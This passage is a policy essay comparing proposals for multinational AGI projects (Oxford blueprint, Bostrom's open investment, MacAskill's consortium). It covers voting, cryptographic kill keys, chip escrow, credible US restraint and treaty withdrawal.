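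*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research group, proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier models together. These are countries with researchers, data and computers but not enough of them to compete alone. The plan excludes the United States and China. Members would pool their resources in a few shared facilities, and none would have to stop its own companies from training models. The blueprint leaves the voting rules to the founders, specifying only that the project should be able to decide quickly.

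In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop advanced AI and that people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He thinks company law and property rights are older and more robust than anything diplomats could invent in time, and that rich and powerful people abroad would have less reason to sabotage a project they partly owned.

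| | Intelsat for AGI | Consortium | Oxford blueprint | Open investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | States and some companies | Member states | Bridge powers | Shareholders anywhere |
| Votes | By investment, with 52% for the United States | Shared among members, without detailed rules | Left to the founders | By class of share |
| Frontier training elsewhere | Only with approval | Banned | Allowed | Up to each government |
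| Chips and weights | Spread among the founders | Held by the Consortium | Shared facilities in member countries | The company's, with some kept abroad |

Under Bostrom's plan, the host state keeps its full authority. If the company is American, Congress can still regulate it, and the government can stop it from developing or selling a dangerous model. The United States would only promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. On the reasoning in *Wimbledon*, a state that makes such promises is exercising its sovereignty rather than dividing it. The promises would also be fragile, since under American law a later Congress can repeal a statute or override a treaty.

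Shareholders who own a small part of the company can also control it. Bostrom imagines three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, the last reserved for founders and other key parties. If 99 per cent of the shares had one vote each and 1 per cent had 1,000, the owners of that 1 per cent would cast 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely. But the American export order of June 2026 would have bound Anthropic no matter who owned it or held a majority of its votes.

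As a partial answer, Bostrom suggests giving several countries a cryptographic key each, which they would use to regularly tell the data centres to keep running. If nine countries had keys and the machines needed messages from at least four, any six countries could stop the machines by staying silent. Shares alone do not give foreign governments this power. Bostrom intends it as a defence against expropriation, but six governments could just as easily use it against a safe model that hurt their own industries.

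Another plan reverses that threshold. An international body would gather most frontier computing in a few guarded sites, under an executive modelled on the Coal and Steel Community's High Authority. A minority of perhaps 30 per cent of member states could switch the chips off, even if the executive objected. The sites would be far from cities so that a state could bomb them as a last resort. A low threshold suits people who mainly fear a reckless project, but it would also let a minority block useful work until the other members paid it to stop blocking.

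### Does pooling make a weak state stronger?

Abecassis and colleagues claim that a partnership would reinforce its members' sovereignty. They argue that a country without frontier AI must either depend on American or Chinese models, whose suppliers may cut it off, or do without them and fall behind. A share in a joint model would guarantee it access and give it more weight in negotiations. This would increase the country's practical power but not its legal authority.

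The argument is sound if the project works, but the paper's own figures show how hard that would be. In the database it uses, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equivalent to about 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. The paper responds that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier while spending less, and that the EU plans five centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. It adds that 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a Canadian who has worked in San Francisco for fifteen years, so it shows only how many of these researchers the project might recruit.

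Most of the chips would also be American, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, so a partnership could replace dependence on American models with dependence on American hardware. This would still be an improvement, because installed chips would keep working after a cut-off, unlike Anthropic's models in Australia. Much would depend on where the joint model ran. If one central body kept the weights and members only had access over the internet, it could cut off a member it had quarrelled with.

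MacAskill's plan requires members to give up more in exchange. The objection is that they would give up their own frontier training for a minority vote, which is worth nothing under a simple majority. The plan is still a good deal for New Zealand, which has no prospect of training a frontier model and would gain a kill switch, part of the key and a share of the profits. South Korea or Germany might reasonably hesitate, because either could hope to have a frontier developer one day and would need American permission for it.

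The bargain is worst for countries that already have developers but are not founders. France would have to stop Mistral from ever training above the limit without approval, then buy its way into a group that the founders can ignore. China would give up a right it is using now. MacAskill admits that his list of founders is unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only way to get any international say over AGI, since the alternative is probably unconditional American control. That defence works for countries with nothing to give up, but China could instead keep building advanced AI itself.

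The smaller founders do have power beyond their votes. The Netherlands could refuse to export the machines that make advanced chips, and Forethought lists this among the threats that might get the United States to negotiate. But a state can carry out such a threat without joining the project. The threat is strongest before the project has bought its chips, so the Dutch would do well to settle the voting rules before then.

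MacAskill has become less sure that any such project is desirable. According to the same footnotes in Forethought's newsletter, he now expects less of an explosion in AI abilities from software improvements alone, and thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. He also worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power in one project.

### Can the strongest member bind itself?

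All of these plans that include the United States depend on it keeping its word after AGI has made it stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the closely related problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. Partners in a joint project have less to fear than rivals do, but they too have to believe that a government will keep its promises once nobody can punish it for breaking them.

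Patell and Guest model the problem as a game. A leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, such as a public promise. The other state then decides whether to attack before the leader gets its AI. If it does not attack, the leader later chooses whether to exploit its advantage.

A state proves little by spending money to look peaceful, because an aggressive state would spend it too and strike later. A penalty for breaking a promise works better. If an aggressive leading state would gain V by exploiting its advantage and lose m by breaking its promise, it keeps the promise only when m is at least as large as V. Suppose the United States would forfeit $500 billion of data centres abroad by seizing the joint project. That loss would deter it if sole control were worth $300 billion, but not if it were worth $5 trillion.

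AGI makes both halves of this calculation worse. It may raise V so far that no penalty a government would agree to today could match it. A president who made the promise sincerely may also be succeeded by one who never wanted it. Bad publicity is an especially weak penalty, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners, and a dominant state might not care what other governments thought.

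One of the more promising ideas in Patell and Guest is to put chips in escrow. The United States would place a large number of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. A party to ordinary escrow can wait until its deposit is returned and then cheat, but these chips can stay abroad indefinitely because the United States can still use them. Half of MacAskill's data centres would already be outside the United States, so his plan contains an escrow of this kind. The United States might try to recover the chips by force, but it would have to reach all of them before the hosts could destroy them, which is harder if they are in several countries.

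Patell and Guest also consider instructing AI systems to respect other states' sovereignty, much as MacAskill's treaty would forbid loyalty to a single country. Developers can't yet make models follow such instructions reliably, and someone with a model's weights can often remove the instructions cheaply. More speculative devices would automatically disable key American assets if the United States struck first. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today, and they are not sure it should. They conclude that restraint is hard to prove to rivals who are certain of American dominance and expect the worst, but more feasible to prove if rivals are unsure of both.

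Joint ownership has an advantage here because partners start with some of the chips and parts of the key, while a rival has only what the United States chooses to offer. This protects partners only as long as the United States needs those chips and key parts. If the joint model helped the United States design better chips, or if officials made a secret copy of the weights, destroying the data centres abroad would punish the United States but not stop it.

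### Leaving with the chips or the weights

MacAskill's draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give 12 months' notice. Lawyers could argue for years over whether a temporary arrangement to build AGI implies that right.

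Suppose Japan leaves anyway, because the project has voted to deploy a model that Japan thinks is unsafe. Japan could keep the chips in its territory, since its police would reach them first. If the project owned the chips, keeping them would be a seizure, and the other founders might disable them before Japan could use them. In Finnveden's version, Japan would own its part and could keep it lawfully. Either way, Japan would lose a member's right to buy advanced chips, so its stock would soon be out of date.

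If Japan left, it could not take the weights, because the project owns them and Japan's part of the key is useless without five others. Destroying that part would not hurt the project either, since the other eight founders would still have more than the six parts they need. A single dissatisfied founder therefore has almost no power over the model. But if four founders left and destroyed their parts, only five parts would remain, and nobody could ever unlock the stored weights again.

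Japan would regain its legal right to train its own models, but using that right would be too damaging. Japan would lose its good standing and its trade in AI the first time it carried out a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission.

The United States would be in a much stronger position after leaving than the other founders would. Half of the chips would be on its territory, the company building the model would probably be American, and so would much of the staff. If the model was running at the time, the United States might also be able to obtain the decrypted weights. An exit clause with identical terms for all nine founders would therefore favour the United States, the member that the other safeguards are meant to restrain.

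The treaty could correct this by promising every departing member a working copy of the model. But any founder could then obtain the weights by resigning, and the project could no longer stop a dangerous model from spreading. The project could safely refund a departing member's investment, but the money would buy little while the remaining members controlled the supply of chips.
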